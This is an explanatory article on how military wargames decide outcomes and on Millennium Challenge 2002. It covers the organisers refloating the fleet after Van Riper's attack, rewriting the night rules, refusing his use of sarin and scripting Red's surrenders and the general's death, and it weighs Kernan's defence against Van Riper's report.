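# Military wargames where rules were changed so the defending side would win

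## How a military wargame decides who wins

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions for opposing sides and an umpire or a model determines the results. Armed forces use wargames to train officers and to test plans and weapons without risking lives. The modern form began in Prussia. In 1824 Georg von Reisswitz, an artillery lieutenant, showed the chief of the general staff a game with large-scale maps, written orders, dice to decide losses and an umpire who moved the pieces. The army sent it to every regiment. Russia, Britain and the United States Navy adopted the game between 1875 and 1887, according to the Australian Army's *Wargaming Handbook* (2022).

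Organisers of wargames, and of large exercises with real troops, have sometimes stopped play, brought destroyed units back or dictated the outcome after the team playing the enemy did too well. Such a change can be a sensible practical adjustment, or it can ruin the exercise as a test. Judging which it is requires some understanding of how a wargame produces a winner.

### Maps, computers and real troops

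In a tabletop game, the forces are counters on a map, and umpires work out what happens when they meet. The method is inexpensive and flexible but can be very slow. Before the Second World War, umpires often needed more than half an hour to work out three minutes of a naval battle, according to the US Naval War College manual *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (McHugh, 1966).

A pure computer simulation has no players once it starts. Programmers write in the commanders' choices beforehand, so analysts can run the same battle repeatedly. McHugh describes analysts using a program called Carmonette to simulate one tank battle perhaps 50 times, which gave them a range of casualty figures. They then altered the tanks and ran the series again.

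A live exercise uses real soldiers, ships and aircraft. It is the most lifelike of the three but in some ways the least free, because safety rules, borders and training objectives limit what commanders may do. Partly for that reason, *War Gamers' Handbook*, a more recent Naval War College manual by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, reserves the word "wargame" for games without real forces. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses the word more broadly and counts the US Navy's fleet manoeuvres of the 1920s and 1930s as "live wargames". Whatever it is called, a live exercise needs a person or a computer to act as referee and announce who has died, because nobody shoots to kill.

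### Who plays and who rules

The players act as commanders. One team plays Blue and another plays the opposing force, which soldiers call Red or OPFOR. Blue is the defending side in the sense that its plan, force or system is being tested, so Blue can be the invader. McHugh mentions German games in the Second World War that tested the plans for attacking France and Russia, and another that helped shape the plan for invading England. In a game about landing in England, the Germans are Blue because their plan is being tested, and the British on the beaches are Red.

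A red team, by contrast, is a group assigned to attack a plan, site, network or AI model to find its weaknesses, whether or not the attack is part of a wargame.

The control group, or white cell, is the staff who run the exercise, set the rules for both sides and can overrule the results. McHugh compares it to an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity". Its director may stop play, reverse an umpire's ruling or a machine's assessment, add units, make weapons stronger or weaker, and revive lost forces if that serves the purpose of the game. Restoring a fleet, as happened in the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, therefore does not in itself break the rules of wargaming.

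The referees' impartiality is harder to secure than their powers. Every professional game has a sponsor, the senior officer or official who asked for it and who normally approves its purpose, objectives and design. Burns and colleagues also list the sponsor as a member of the control cell, the group that referees the game. If the sponsor has a stake in Blue's plan, then one of the referees has an interest in the result.

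### One clash, from the order to the loss

Adjudication means deciding what happens when the two sides clash, using dice, a computer model or judgment. *Take That Hill!*, a teaching game by Philip Sabin of King's College London, is small enough to show the whole process, and the Australian Army publishes the rules. A Blue platoon attacks across a map of hexagons, over open ground, towards a hill where one enemy section has dug in.

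Suppose a single Blue section lies three hexagons from the hill and its commander orders it to fire.

1. Blue rolls a six-sided die. The number must be higher than the range, so a 4, 5 or 6 hits, a chance of one half. Blue rolls a 3 and misses.
2. The enemy section fires back. Its number need only equal the range, so it hits on a 3, 4, 5 or 6, a chance of two thirds. It rolls a 4.
3. Blue's hit counter moves up one space.

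The enemy section can fire this turn only if Blue's shot fails, because a successful shot would suppress it. Blue's risk of a loss in this exchange is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one in three. The score is Blue's losses plus the number of turns elapsed. Blue wins by reaching the hill with a score of 10 or less, draws with 11 to 15, and loses once the score reaches 16.

If the rule changes slightly so that Blue too hits when the die equals the range, Blue's chance of a hit rises to two thirds and its risk of a loss drops to 1/3 × 2/3, or two in nine. This cuts Blue's expected losses by a third, and a spectator watching the dice would see nothing odd.

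Umpires don't always leave the matter to dice. In an example of McHugh's, a submarine commander manoeuvres skilfully and fires a torpedo with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a destroyer. Under free adjudication the umpire, who may be an old submariner, admires the approach and rules a hit. Under rigid adjudication the umpire consults a chance device and accepts the answer, including the one miss in five. Semi-rigid adjudication starts the same way, but the director can overrule a miss, either because the commander deserved better or because "it will make a better game" with the destroyer sunk. (The UK Ministry of Defence adds a fourth method, in which players and adjudicators settle the result by collective opinion.)

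That last reason for overruling the miss is unrelated to how torpedoes perform. It is a fair reason in a classroom, but in a study of whether destroyers survive submarines, the director would be choosing the result that the study was meant to find.

### Adjudication by computer in Global 21

Computer models seem like a way to remove this sort of discretion, and the US Naval War College tested them on a large scale in Global 21, a wargame it ran for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (November 2026), Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, who all work at the college, call it the largest wargame in the college's history and report that more than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days.

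In the college's traditional games, players write orders, adjudicators carry them out in the role of subordinate commanders, experts judge the fighting, and play moves on to the next turn. For Global 21, the organisers added a suite of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard, which helped to determine whether one side could detect, locate and follow certain surface ships of the other. While the model ran, a Red and a Blue "Battle Watch" followed events minute by minute and made the tactical decisions it required, within the limits of the players' orders. Analysts then had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the Battle Watch.

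Philip Costello, an engineer who has brought such models to the college's games, told DVIDS, the American military's media service, that a model supplies "hard data", whereas the alternative is a group of experts debating. Compton and colleagues are more reserved, and think a model is worth using where physics governs the outcome more than judgment does, such as in determining which sensor detects which ship. They also worry that designers will shape a game around what the software can process, and that staff without the right expertise will trust its output too readily.

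A 1966 U.S. Naval Institute article warned that a programmer who settles the basic design decisions without referring them to superiors has "thrown his own bias into the play". Using a model prevents the umpire's mood from affecting a single engagement, but whoever chooses the inputs then has the discretion the umpire had. Those choices are usually made before play begins, when no opponent is there to object.

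The use of computer models to help adjudicate wargames is spreading. The US Air Force used physics-based models to inform rulings in a two-week game with more than 150 participants, ExecutiveGov reported in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*. A few seminars at the Army War College have tried using language models to speed adjudication, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026).

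### Why the purpose of an exercise matters

In free play, both sides choose their own actions and either can win. Scripting fixes actions or results in advance, regardless of what the players decide. A reset restores destroyed forces or returns the game to an earlier point so that play can continue. Whether scripting or a reset is harmful depends on the purpose of the exercise.

A reset does almost no harm if the purpose is training. A staff that loses its ships on the first morning of a two-week exercise has learned something, and it will learn more if it gets the ships back than if it goes home. Scripted events can also be useful for training. Burns and colleagues describe one-sided games in which the control group feeds prepared events to a single team of players. A reset also does little harm when the purpose is to rehearse a plan, because participants need to practice every phase, including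 those after a possible disaster. Completing the rehearsal shows that they know their parts, but it isn't evidence that the plan would work against an enemy.

When a wargame tests a concept, the organisers collect observations that support or refute it. If Red sinks the fleet on the first morning, that may be the most valuable observation of the fortnight. The director may still have good reason to refloat the ships, because the later phases could also provide lessons. But the results after that point show only what might happen if the fleet survives, and a report that omits this condition misstates them.

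Going back to try another line of play is part of the method in exploratory games, which have no fixed idea to refute. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a business wargame at FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, that examined a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The FMC players could not make the deal work. The company's head, who had long favoured the merger, had them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the outcome stayed the same. He finally asked why nobody had told him the idea was so dumb, and an employee answered, "Because it was your idea, boss." The replays strengthened the finding because each gave the merger another chance to succeed.

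Resetting a wargame can be reasonable even in a test, because one run proves little and a Red victory may owe a good deal to luck. The UK Ministry of Defence points out in its handbook that a wargame can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. It also cautions against "moderation", the habit of nudging extreme results towards the average, because this can hide how badly a plan copes with misfortune. After a freak result, it is better to play again and keep both results.

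McHugh advised designers to choose either experience for the players or information for commanders as the main aim, while accepting that every game provides some of both. The two aims conflict when one exercise must fully serve both, because a reset that the director orders for training also alters the test meant to inform commanders.

### Where someone can alter the result

The hill game has five places where a person could tilt the outcome, and a full-sized exercise has the same five.

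A designer can influence who wins in four places. The first is the starting conditions. A designer could put a weaker enemy on the hill or give Blue better weapons. McHugh noted in 1966 that some teaching games tended to credit the friendly side with the weapons of 1970 and the enemy with those of 1960. The second is the permitted actions. A rule that forbade the enemy to fire at moving troops would let Blue get most of the way up the hill, though in a live exercise a restriction on Red may exist for genuine safety reasons. The third is adjudication, where changing "higher than" to "equal to" removed a third of Blue's expected losses. The fourth is the reset, which in the hill game means sliding the hit counter back to zero.

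The last is the written report. Its author could leave every die roll alone and write that the platoon took the hill, without adding that it did so on the second attempt. At the Naval War College, the sponsor receives a full report within about two months, along with an executive briefing of 10 to 20 slides. Burns and colleagues tell analysts to write with the report's value to the sponsor in mind. This is good advice for getting a report read, but the slides can easily omit a qualification that the full report includes.

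Changes made early are harder to spot than changes made late, because an enemy who is too weak from the start looks like ordinary game design, while everyone in the room notices when a sunken ship reappears.

### Five questions for each case

Since directors hold these powers legitimately, the bare fact that one of them used a power settles nothing. Five questions do more:

1. What did the organisers change?
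2. Who ordered the change?
3. What reason did they give for it?
4. Did they record it?
5. What did anyone later claim from the result?

The second question matters because an order from a neutral umpire should be judged differently from one given by the officer whose plan is being tested. The fourth determines how well outsiders can answer the others. After Global 21, Compton and colleagues recommended keeping a time-stamped record that links each player decision to the player's reasons and the adjudicated outcome, and that notes who recorded each observation and in what role. A reader could use such a log to find the exact point where a director intervened.

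The fifth question is often the most important. A director who turns McHugh's missed torpedo into a hit so that a class of young officers can practise rescuing a crew does no harm. But if the same hit is used in a study of how many escorts a convoy needs, the navy's figure will depend on the director's wish for a better game.

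## Millennium Challenge 2002: the attack, the restored fleet and the script

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American military experiment held from 24 July to 15 August 2002. A simulated enemy in the Persian Gulf crippled a United States fleet in one morning. The organisers ruled that most of the ships could keep fighting, and over the following days they took more and more decisions away from the enemy commander.

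That man was Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general. His report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), is a better source than the later interviews that many retellings rely on. He finished it three days before the exercise ended, and the Pentagon kept it secret until it released a redacted version in 2024. Van Riper was angry when he wrote it and could see only Red's side of the game. But he grades each complaint by how badly it damaged the test, sometimes finding the damage minor, and he reproduces several of the organisers' messages with their dates and times.

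### What the exercise was for

US Joint Forces Command, whose job was to develop ways for the army, navy, air force and marines to fight together, ran the exercise on the orders of Congress. The command wanted to test a concept called "rapid decisive operations". According to the summary of its official report, which the Hoover Institution has put online, the exercise was meant to find out whether a joint task force could carry out such operations within the decade.

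Two other ideas supported the concept. "Effects-based operations" meant choosing an effect on the enemy, such as a loss of will, then using diplomacy, economic pressure, information or weapons to produce it. "Operational net assessment" meant studying the enemy's politics, economy and society along with its armed forces, and storing the results in a database for commanders.

The exercise was therefore a test of a concept, but the planning papers left some doubt about that. Van Riper quotes the exercise directive, which said the purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations. A demonstration, unlike an assessment, needs the concept to work. The analysis plan defined success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept, and did not include rejection.

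The exercise is usually said to have cost $250 million, which is the figure Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* gives for the whole three-week event. The command itself paid much less. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Military Transformation* (2002) that the command had about $103 million for joint experiments that year and planned to spend about half of it on this one. The services paid to operate their own forces, so the larger figure presumably includes their spending and earlier preparation.

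About 13,500 people took part. General William "Buck" Kernan, the head of the command, described the arrangements to reporters in September 2002 (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). Real troops and aircraft operated at nine sites across the United States while staffs at 17 others fought a simulated war, using 42 computer models that the command had linked. A real parachute drop and a simulated missile attack were part of the same campaign, so a delay in the simulation could leave real aircraft waiting.

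The scenario was set in 2007. Red was a Gulf state recovering from an earthquake, where a rogue general controlled the south and held four disputed islands. Officials did not name the country. *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), a column in the October issue of the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, placed the war in Iran but found that the regime behaved more like Iraq's. Van Riper played the general, and an ambassador played the country's supreme leader. The two men hid their intentions from each other, as their real counterparts might.

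Blue, the American task force, was the attacker in the scenario. It had to open the shipping lanes, eliminate Red's chemical and biological weapons and end the general's regional ambitions. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led Blue's staff of 350, while Red had 90 people. Gary Luck, a retired general, led the control group.

The exercise was set in 2007, which favoured Blue. Red's planners had to document every weapon they wanted, and the standard for acceptance seemed high to Van Riper. Blue received an airborne laser, two destroyers of a planned new class and a supply of ship-launched interceptors for shooting down ballistic missiles. Blue fired 117 of these interceptors, although the navy did not expect its first 50 until 2008. Van Riper thought nobody should draw any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence, though he found the simulation too coarse to show what difference most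 of the other future weapons had made.

### Unified Vision 2001 and the promise of free play

Van Riper had reason to be suspicious before he started. A year earlier he had led the enemy, a landlocked regional power, in another of the command's exercises, Unified Vision 2001. Micah Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officials, reports that at a crucial moment the control group told Van Riper that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried ballistic missiles. Blue's commander had never known where they were. The control group ruled this way because it assumed that future American sensors would find such missiles.

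Such an assumption may be acceptable in a game about what to do once the missiles are gone. But the command then told Congress that Unified Vision had corroborated effects-based operations. Van Riper protested that this was untrue, and by Zenko's account he received a promise that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise."

Kernan chose him for the following year anyway, describing him as a "devious sort of guy" and a solid professional. At a press briefing on 18 July 2002, six days before play began, Kernan repeated the promise, saying "This is free play" and that the opposing force had "the ability to win here". DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* records him saying there that he expected some of the things under test to fail and most of them to work. He also planned to pass any breakthroughs to commanders in the field immediately, so it was urgent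 that the results be reliable.

By September, Kernan wished he had not used the words "free play". He explained that every exercise has constraints, from safety rules to the hours when aircraft are available.

### The ultimatum and the attack of 27 July

The organisers refused some of Red's moves before the exercise opened. The scenario left 17 days between the last preparatory event and the first day of play. In that gap, Blue's carrier group, amphibious ships and minesweepers entered the Gulf with the first army and air force units. Red had planned to obstruct them with mines and with missiles fired from disguised merchant ships, but the control group did not allow it, on the grounds that Blue could not revise its orders during the gap. Van Riper rated the damage to the test as moderate. The decision also meant that the American fleet was already inside the Gulf, within Red's reach, when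 play began.

Blue's diplomacy was mostly threats. On the afternoon of 23 July, a day before the official start, it delivered a note warning that American forces would use all necessary means to stop a list of actions by the general. A second document, dated 25 July, made eight demands and gave Red until 10 am Eastern time on 27 July to meet them. Zenko writes that the last demand was surrender. Van Riper read the deadline as the hour Blue would attack. The Bush administration had recently announced a policy of striking first against threats, and he decided to strike Blue first.

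Red's commander tried twice to open talks, without success. On 26 July he tested Blue's alertness by sending up about two thirds of the aircraft he intended to use. He kept them over land, and Blue did not react. Blue ought to have known what such flights might mean, because an intelligence assessment dated 15 July had already described Red's air training over water. The assessment said the pattern was consistent with preparations to hit a valuable American ship with air-launched and surface-launched weapons almost simultaneously.

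Red gave few other clues. Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept almost anything electronic, so he used couriers for his most sensitive orders, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. His officers knew one another well and worked from broad instructions, so they needed fewer messages. The control group had trouble adjudicating this because its staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain communications sites, Red would switch to mobile phones and satellite links, where Blue could listen in. They dropped the assumption only after Red briefed them in detail.

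Early on 27 July a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait, and Van Riper attacked. Red fired missiles from launchers on land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and the salvo overwhelmed the fleet's defences. "The whole thing was over in five, maybe ten minutes," he told Zenko. His report gives only one precise time from that morning, for a separate part of the fighting. Blue shot down 12 of Red's ballistic missiles between 11.01 and 11.14 Greenwich time, just after seven o'clock on the American east coast. Those missiles probably belonged to the same attack, in which case Red moved about three hours before the ultimatum expired.

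Van Riper's own report gives little support to the popular claim that swarms of explosive-laden speedboats, as well as missiles, did much of the damage. Zenko describes the boats making suicide attacks on the fleet, but Van Riper lists small boats with the fishing fleet, pirates, mini-submarines and captured freighters as unconventional assets that Red used, and then writes, "These had minimal effects." A reporter at Kernan's September briefing also understood from Van Riper that cruise missiles had caused most of the losses. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of what speedboats can do to a navy, though people cite it as proof.

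### How many ships Red sank

Luck telephoned Kernan and, according to Zenko, told him, "Sir, Van Riper just slimed all of the ships." Bell admitted that Red had "sunk my damn navy". When a reporter suggested to Kernan in September that Blue had lost its fleet, he answered, "True, it was."

The number of ships is less certain. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Nate Jones, who got Van Riper's report released, also gives 19 in his 2024 *Washington Post* story, *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Other retellings give 16, made up of one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships.

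Van Riper's report helps to explain why the figures vary. He relied on a retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare who had commanded a unit that teaches sailors damage control. The officer assessed the missile hits ship by ship, and his list of losses included four amphibious ships, one fewer than in the other accounts. He repeatedly described ships as "out of action", which can mean crippled or sunk, so the number of ships "sunk" depends on which entries are counted.

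The expert also revised his findings after technicians discovered that a fault in the way the models were linked prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. He struck out every hit by an air-launched missile and repeated the assessment, which saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. Critics of the attack have blamed the simulation for Red's success, but this experienced officer reached almost the same result after correcting for a known fault. His correction did not deal with every possible fault. Gallup, Schacher and Jensen (2003), in *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet*, an analysis of the navy's part in the exercise, warned that Blue could lose ships simply because the people operating them in the simulation handled them badly.

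The control group ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. In Van Riper's table, the control group's column lists as fully operational several vessels that the expert had put out of action. Van Riper writes that the total was "re-engineered" and that the control group based it on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise". By his account, the organisers worked out how many ships Blue needed for the next phase and derived the losses from that.

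Van Riper uses quotation marks but does not name the person he is quoting. Zenko's interviews support his account, however. Kernan told Zenko that he directed the control group to refloat the ships, and that he had little choice because troops were waiting to carry out a live assault. The four losses stood, so only part of the fleet returned, contrary to the legend.

Van Riper writes that the control group's rulings continued to differ from the model's results throughout the exercise, and that this affected land and air forces too.

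### New rules for the night

The organisers had already declared the hours from 9 pm to 9 am "non-experimental", which meant that Red could take no significant offensive action at night except in response to Blue. Their stated reason was that Blue lacked the staff and simulation operators to work around the clock.

After the attack on the fleet, they rewrote the rule twice in quick succession. A message sent at 5.17 pm on 28 July allowed Red's land forces to move but not to start major combat. It forbade Red's ships to move and its submarines to attack. Red was allowed to engage a Blue ship it detected moving, but the message added that this was "not supposed to happen" because Blue was going to stay put.

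A further message at 3.40 am on 29 July let both sides move on land and at sea. Red's ships could not "stalk" Blue's or move within range of resting ships. On land, the rule was that "Red forces will not initiate combat but Blue may."

Van Riper counts "three changes of rules in as many days", but elsewhere in the report he describes an opening rule and two revisions, so three versions in three days may be more accurate. He thought the rewriting distracted his staff for two days but had minimal effect on the assessment. The underlying ban on attacking at night was a significant limitation, and he advised against using any results from those hours.

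Later accounts have made the rule sound both milder and harsher than it was. Zenko writes that neither side could initiate an attack at night, which is fairer to Red than the message of 29 July. Jones writes that Red could not initiate combat but American forces could, without mentioning that this applied to the night hours, which makes the restriction sound total.

### Orders that bypassed the Red commander

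Blue was supposed to land troops by air and sea, and real units were ready to do so, but Blue had not yet weakened Red's defences enough. The organisers said it had "not set conditions" for a forced entry. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending instructions about Red's forces directly to the retired army colonel playing Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper writes that from then on the exercise director and Blue's senior mentor, an experienced officer who advised that side, set the main battlefield conditions, which meant that Blue's adviser was partly directing Red.

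Two messages from that day show how the system worked. The first, at 4.10 pm, went through Red's air defences type by type. Some were "already dead". Others were "illuminating", meaning that their radars were switched on, which makes a missile battery easy to find and bomb. The message then described a procedure in two phases:

1. For 13 hours, Red's air defences would "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes".
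2. If any survived, the control group would turn them off during the following two hours.

Blue's bombers still carried out their strikes, but under this arrangement the route for Blue's transport aircraft would be clear at the end of the second phase no matter how many targets the bombers hit.

By 8.32 pm the second phase looked necessary. The sender of the next message wrote that he had been "working most of the day" to let the task force proceed, because a real-world event was driving the simulation. A missile unit at a site called Ajo was still active near the flight path, so it looked as if "we will have to turn off" Ajo. He was also adjusting the number of Red troops on the ground objectives to get suitable force ratios.

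Zenko also reports that Van Riper and others remembered the control group telling Red to place its air defences in the open and forbidding it to fire on the V-22 aircraft carrying marines or the C-130 transports. When Van Riper complained to Kernan, Kernan told him he was "playing out of character". Van Riper then advised his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and gave up command six days into the exercise. He stayed on as an adviser, contrary to versions in which he stormed out, and so was able to document the following two weeks.

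Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded the air component, later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences and let other forces follow. This may be partly sound, because Blue had destroyed some batteries before the instructions of 29 July went out. But any batteries destroyed afterwards were under orders to reveal themselves and let themselves be hit, which anyone using Hobbins's remark to justify buying more stealth aircraft would need to know.

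### The refused nerve agent

Also on 29 July, Van Riper announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, the next day if Blue invaded the Red mainland. Chemical weapons were his strongest answer to a better-equipped opponent, and GAO listed them among the capabilities an enemy like Red could have. The exercise director refused, saying that a chemical attack did not fit the personality the organisers had created for the Red general. Van Riper replied in his report that the command's own adversary specialists had developed the personality he was using, and that it clearly included a willingness to use chemical weapons in those circumstances.

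On 1 August the chief of staff, by then acting as Red's commander, asked again. The organisers refused, this time because the exercise was classified only as secret and Blue's response would involve more highly classified plans. Two days later Red learned that Blue's senior mentor was taking control of the location of Red's chemical weapons. In September, Kernan gave reporters a third explanation, that transport aircraft were available for only a short time.

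All three reasons could be true at once. The first is the weakest, because it assumes the script had already settled what an enemy might do, when that was in dispute. Van Riper judged that the refusal would significantly hamper any assessment of the concepts, which is hard to dispute because the enemy's strategy depended on such weapons. Red still got some use from the weapons by moving them around as bait, which repeatedly drew Blue's troops into unfavourable fights.

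On 5 August, during Blue's search for the weapons, its commander decided to bomb the last remaining store of chemical warheads instead of risking more soldiers. The control group ruled that the bombs had been completely effective and had caused no casualties. In September Kernan told reporters about what may have been the same strike. He said that someone on the staff had chosen a munition without full information about the target, and that the result would have been "horrific" for civilians. If it was the same strike, the organisers understood the danger to civilians by then, but they had removed the consequences from the game.

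### Two surrenders and a planned death

From the end of July the control group increasingly chose an outcome first and then wrote events that led to it. For example, while planning its assault on all four disputed islands, Blue found that it could not gather enough force to attack the remaining defenders with favourable odds. On 5 August the control group directed Red to script the surrender of two islands, so that Blue would need to plan for and attack only the other two.

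Van Riper considers three explanations. The designers might have made Red too strong from the start. Blue's operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate. Or the computer models might have left Red with more troops than it should have had after the earlier fighting. Only the second would count against the concept. A free-play assault, or even a pause to examine the troop numbers, might have revealed which was right, but the scripted surrender removed that opportunity.

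The organisers also scripted the enemy general's death. Blue wanted to capture or kill him, so on 1 August Red placed his location in the simulation, where Blue's sensors could look for him but did not find him. From 5 August the organisers scripted his whereabouts each day until his death in a special operations raid on 9 August, which Van Riper calls his "preplanned demise". They also wrote intelligence reports that put the general and a terrorist leader in the same place so that Blue could attack both. Finding such a man was the sort of task the new methods were meant to make easier, so the useful result was Blue's failure to find him in the four days before the scripting began.

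An earlier plan to raid a terrorist group called Black Star and a front company may have done more harm to the evidence. On 1 August, Blue's commander presented the plan at a review as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, special operations staff inside the control group had given Blue the information directly, and it had not come from the assessment's database. The organisers later worked backwards to connect the plan to the database. Someone reading only the final record would have found a raid supported by a database entry and an apparent success for the concept.

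Despite this help, Blue's campaign was slow. Van Riper counts 23 days in the scenario, from 12 July to 3 August, before Blue had moved enough forces and begun its offensive. According to Zenko, Blue achieved most of its aims, destroying Red's navy and air force and reopening the shipping lanes. Red still held the southern mainland when hostilities ended.

### What the command admitted, and when

Van Riper concluded on 12 August that the result had been "preordained from at least 31 July" and that the command could credibly present the event only as a training exercise. He gave six copies of his report to senior leaders and, he told Zenko, heard nothing back. An email containing his complaints reached the *Army Times*. On 16 August, the day after the exercise ended, the paper's Sean Naylor reported his charge that the organisers had rigged the game so that it "appeared to validate" the concepts.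 *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post by Fabius Maximus, excerpts the story.

Senior officers denied it, and Kernan insisted that nobody had fixed the outcome in advance. But he considered only two of the four main concepts ready to go forward, and said of effects-based operations, "it ain't ready yet." The GAO auditors were less careful, writing in a report published two weeks after the exercise that it had "validated the results of earlier experiments" on rapid decisive operations.

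The command's own 752-page official report later confirmed Van Riper's main complaint. In passages that Zenko quotes, the command acknowledged that it had restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", and that the scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory". It also conceded that the changes to the rules of engagement had caused confusion and potentially given Blue an advantage, which is close to what Van Riper had written about the night rules. These admissions are stronger evidence than his report, since the command had good reason to leave them out. Jones found gentler language in the same document, where the command called the exercise a "major milestone" and the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

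One contemporary record seems to contradict the admission. Gallup and colleagues wrote in April 2003 that the organisers had chosen "nearly complete free-play, vice scripted events" ("vice" is naval usage for "instead of"). They regretted this choice because free play left no opportunity to reset the conditions and repeat the same test. But they were studying how the navy's staff made its plans and had no control over the wider scenario, and the orders that removed Red's freedom went to Red's headquarters. Gallup and colleagues also complained that play bore little real relation to planning, so planners could not tell whether a plan had worked. Staff in a scripted game would have had the same difficulty, though Gallup and colleagues attributed it to the mixture of methods.

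Accounts differ on when the official admission became public. Zenko gives 2010 in one place and ten years after the exercise in another, while Jones gives 2012. The document's case number in the Pentagon's reading room begins with 12, the prefix for requests logged in the 2012 fiscal year, so the later date is more likely. For about a decade, then, the public debated the exercise without access to the command's own finding.

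Van Riper's report took even longer to be released. Jones requested it in 2013 after noticing a mention of it in the old *Army Times* story. He was then working at the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that seeks the release of government records. Five government bodies reviewed the request. The declassification stamp on the first page is dated 11 April 2024, and some passages remain blacked out.

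## Millennium Challenge 2002: the case for and against the changes

General Kernan answered Van Riper's complaints in public on 17 September 2002, a month after the exercise ended. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's programme of experiments, joined him. In the transcript, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, Kernan said that much of Van Riper's criticism was valid from Red's point of view, but he flatly denied that anyone had decided the result beforehand.

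### Kernan's defence

Kernan blamed the loss of the fleet partly on the way the simulation tracked live ships. Amphibious ships can train only in certain lanes off the American coast, because merchant ships use the same waters. The simulation copied the positions of the live ships, so when they entered a lane, Blue's simulated fleet jumped to within sight of the enemy shore. The navy would normally have kept it beyond the horizon, far enough away for its defences to work. Kernan said that nobody had anticipated the jump, and that Red attacked at about the same moment.

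He also described a fault in the model of the ships' defences. The navy had built the model for war on the open sea, but this scenario was full of airliners and merchant ships. The simulated defences began firing at civilian traffic as soon as the organisers turned them on, so the organisers switched that part of the model off.

He next argued that the troops in the exercise had to land at a fixed time and in a few training areas. The exercise could use C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, because the operations that followed the September 2001 attacks needed them. In a war, a commander would wait until the enemy's defences were weak enough, or look for another place to land.

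Finally, he insisted that Millennium Challenge was an experiment, meant to test ideas. He thought Van Riper had treated it as an exercise and concentrated on beating Blue.

General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offered a simpler argument for reviving Blue. A blog post, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective*, quotes him as saying that a force killed on the first day can sit idle for the next 13, or "you put me back to life" and it provides 13 more days of experiment. This understated his case, since Red attacked on the fourth day and 19 days remained.

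### Where the ships were

Kernan's story about the lanes is plausible. The control group's messages to Red put missile launchers at Newport Beach, California, and Ajo, Arizona, so the simulated enemy coast was apparently mapped onto the real American one. The live ships were off San Diego, so a simulation that copied their positions could easily have placed them within range of Red's missiles.

It is less clear how much of the loss this explains. Kernan was talking about the ships for the landing, and only four or five of the 16 to 19 ships that Red put out of action were amphibious, depending on the account. He did say that the simulation moved all the icons, so the escorts may have moved too, but he gave no numbers or distances. Blue's own plan had also brought its carrier group into the Gulf before play began.

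A reporter asked Cash whether fighting in crowded coastal waters was exactly what the navy said it wanted to practise. Cash did not accept that description of the exercise, but he didn't use the models' faults as an excuse. He asked why Blue's staff had failed to anticipate the danger, and suggested that the command's new concepts were more to blame than the navy.

Cash, who could see what both sides were doing throughout, told reporters that the attack had not surprised him. He and his colleagues had seen it coming and wondered why Blue's staff did not. Blue's commander had sensed that something was wrong, apparently from talking to other commanders, but his staff's advice did not match his instinct. The staff was relying on operational net assessment, a database meant to let Blue understand its enemy, which Cash said had "obviously" failed.

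The staff's failure to notice preparations for an attack matters more than the number of ships Red hit. Putting the fleet in the wrong place could change that number, but it does not explain the failure.

### The missing defences

The disabled defence model is a better argument for Blue, and Van Riper's report, which the National Security Archive published, answers only part of it. His naval expert corrected for the problem by assuming, generously to Blue, that working defences would have stopped every missile launched from an aircraft. This saved only the *Antietam*, because missiles fired from land and from other ships had done enough damage by themselves.

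Kernan and Van Riper may have been describing the same fault. If the organisers switched off the defences only against aircraft and the missiles they carried, the expert had dealt with the problem. But if the defences were also off against missiles fired from the surface, the expert's list still included hits that a working defence might have prevented. Kernan could not settle which was true when a reporter asked about cruise missiles. He said he had not had a chance to assess what had happened, and that the missing defences were a possible explanation.

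The obvious remedy was to rerun the attack with the ships farther out and the defences working, but neither general mentioned having done so. Kernan did say he would prefer to test most concepts in simulation, where the organisers can stop, go back and repeat a failed run until they have the data they need, without wasting the troops' time.

### Did Red exploit the game?

Some naval writers go further than Kernan and argue that Red won by exploiting the rules of the exercise. Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a post on a blog about warships, makes the case well. A carrier group in a real war can hide among merchant ships across a wide area, but in an exercise, safety rules confine it to a small patch of sea. An opposing commander who knows or guesses where that patch is has an advantage that no real enemy would have. The blogger thinks Van Riper almost certainly used such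 an advantage, and that refusing to reset the game after his victory would have been "horrifically stupid".

The post also reports that Stuart Slade, a naval analyst, accused Red of making up the forces it used and said its small boats would probably have sunk under the weight of their missiles.

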